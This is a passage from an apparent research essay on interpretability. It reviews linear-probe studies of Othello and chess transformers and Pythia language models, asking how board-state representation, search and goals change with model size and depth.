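Yuan and Søgaard take these scores as evidence that different architectures learn similar features of the board. But after training on 20,000 random games, the models still choose illegal moves 24 to 38% of the time, so they probably represent the board poorly. The similarity may come from simpler information, such as the move number or which squares are occupied. Oddly, Bart and Mistral align much better without matched positions than with them, which suggests the score depends heavily on the fitting procedure.

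They also report that all seven models reach up to 99% accuracy in unsupervised grounding, meaning that a model trained only on moves can identify the right positions on a board without labels linking the two. That figure describes only the best cases, so it doesn't show whether grounding improves with size.

The effect of size is clearer within model families than between them. With 20,000 games, larger versions of GPT-2, T5 and Flan-T5 made fewer illegal moves than smaller ones. But the three 7-billion-parameter models had the highest error rates of the seven models on the same number of random games. For LLaMA-2 and Mistral, Yuan and Søgaard trained only small added matrices and left the other weights fixed, so most of the parameters in these models' total counts could not adapt to the game.

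Measuring how closely layers align across models could help decide whether to extrapolate by layer number or by relative depth. Yuan and Søgaard compared the layers of GPT-2 and Flan-T5 and found high similarity between corresponding layers, especially near the end. Both models have 12 decoder layers, so the two rules predict the same matches. Karvonen's 8-layer and 16-layer chess models would distinguish the rules, because layer 6 of the smaller model could align best with either layer 6 of the larger one (the same layer number) or layer 12 (the same relative depth). This comparison would test whether the whole computation spreads across the additional layers, while a board probe tests only the board state.

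### One model with several sets of rules

*MetaOthello* trains each model on two games at once, then compares the directions that linear probes find for each game's board. These comparisons are within one network, so they don't test whether separately trained networks share a representation.

In one pair, standard Othello shares the network with a variant that flips only the two outermost trapped discs. The probe directions for the two games have a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the early and later layers. A second variant deletes trapped discs and allows moves next to any disc of the player's own colour. Its probe directions have a similarity of about 0.67 to those for standard Othello, which rises above 0.90 in most layers after a rotation that best aligns the two sets. The third pair uses the same rules but scrambled token names, and a rotation raises the similarity from 0.03 to 0.98.

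Rotating one set of random directions to fit another gives a score of 0.68, so part of each aligned score comes from the fitting. Yuan and Søgaard's scores need their own baseline, because this one depends on the number and width of the vectors. *MetaOthello* also provides causal evidence, since editing one game's board with the other game's probe changes the model's moves nearly as well as using the correct probe.

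These results suggest that the format in which the models represent the board depends little on the names of the tokens or the details of the rules. This is some reason to expect similar formats in larger models, but the study used models of only one size and explicitly leaves the effect of scale open.

The study provides another way to test the extrapolation rules. In the model trained on both standard Othello and the variant with fewer flips, probes beat a simple baseline at identifying the game in progress only from layer 5 onwards. In a 16-layer version, probes should first beat the baseline at layer 5 under the equal-layer rule, or at about layer 10 if the computation stretches in proportion to depth.

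### Why the largest chess transformers don't extend the curve

Some chess transformers are much larger than Karvonen's, but most receive the board as input. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to 270 million parameters, 16 layers and a width of 1,024. These models take a 77-token description of the current position and learn to estimate the value of each possible move. A probe that finds the board in one of them shows only that the model has kept its input, not how many layers it takes to compute a board from moves.

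These models are given the board, yet the share of chess puzzles they solved still rose with size, from 88.9% at 9 million parameters to 95.4% at 270 million. None of this gain can come from better tracking of past moves. When a larger model that sees only moves plays better, the improvement may likewise have little to do with how accurately it represents the board.

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) give the transformer one token per square, with the board turned to the perspective of the player to move. Their largest model of human play has 79 million parameters and predicts 57.1% of human moves. They compare it with ALLIE, a 355-million-parameter model that predicts 55.7% without search. ALLIE is an exception among the large chess models because it reads the list of moves, so probing each of its layers could extend the chess curve to about seven times the parameters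 of Karvonen's larger model. The extension would be loose, because ALLIE's training also differs from that of Karvonen's model.

### Evidence from general language models

General language models could extend the curve of probe accuracy to larger models, but evidence that they can play a game doesn't show where in their layers the board is represented. Ruoss and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct the moves of chess games as text, and it solved 66.5% of their puzzles. It must keep some track of the pieces to do this, but its weights are not public, so outside researchers can't probe it.

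*Tracking World States with Language Models*, a 2025 workshop paper, tests behaviour, which requires no access to a model's activations. It compares the legal moves in the position a model predicts with those in the true position, and finds that general language models struggle to maintain a coherent state over long sequences. This method can't distinguish a model that no longer encodes the board from one that still encodes it but fails to use it.

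Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, used linear probes to study a simpler kind of state than a board. Each prompt lists six name-task pairs, adds distracting text and asks for the task paired with one name. They probed a fixed middle layer in each of five general language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Guessing among the six tasks would be right 16.7% of the time.

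At 160 and 410 million parameters, the probes ended training at or barely above this level. At 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion, they reached 65 to 71%. Extrapolating from the two smallest models would have missed this jump, and extrapolating from the 1- and 1.4-billion-parameter models would have given little reason to expect further gains. Depth alone can't explain the jump, because the 1-billion-parameter Pythia is twice as wide as the 410-million-parameter one but has fewer layers (16 rather than 24).

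This doesn't establish a similar threshold for boards, because the pairings in the prompt stay fixed while a board changes with every move. Testing only the middle layer could also miss information elsewhere in the smaller models and can't distinguish between the equal-layer and equal-fraction rules.

Steering the activations of the fully trained 1.4-billion-parameter model with the probe raised its accuracy from 32% to 75%. The same method raised the 6.9-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 32% to 60%. A probe could therefore recover many correct answers that the model didn't give in both cases. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that the probe's success doesn't show why the model went wrong.

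Training on ordinary text doesn't clearly help a model learn a board game. Yuan and Søgaard's GPT-2 made illegal moves 26.8% of the time when trained from scratch on 20,000 random Othello games, and 32.4% when pretrained on text first. The larger models in their study gave mixed results.

### Boards, search and goals

Even if larger models always encode the board accurately, this is weak evidence about whether they search ahead or have a goal. Searching requires considering positions that could follow the current one, which a representation of the current board doesn't include. Othello-GPT encodes the board accurately, but it was trained on random legal moves, so its training didn't reward looking for winning moves or preferring them.

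Evidence of search requires separate tests. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) probes a chess network for the squares of future moves. The probes are generally most accurate at layer 13 and less accurate for moves further ahead. They also identify the opponent's future moves well, but activation patching, which replaces activations to test their effect, shows no strong response for those moves. The network may therefore not use the information the probes find.
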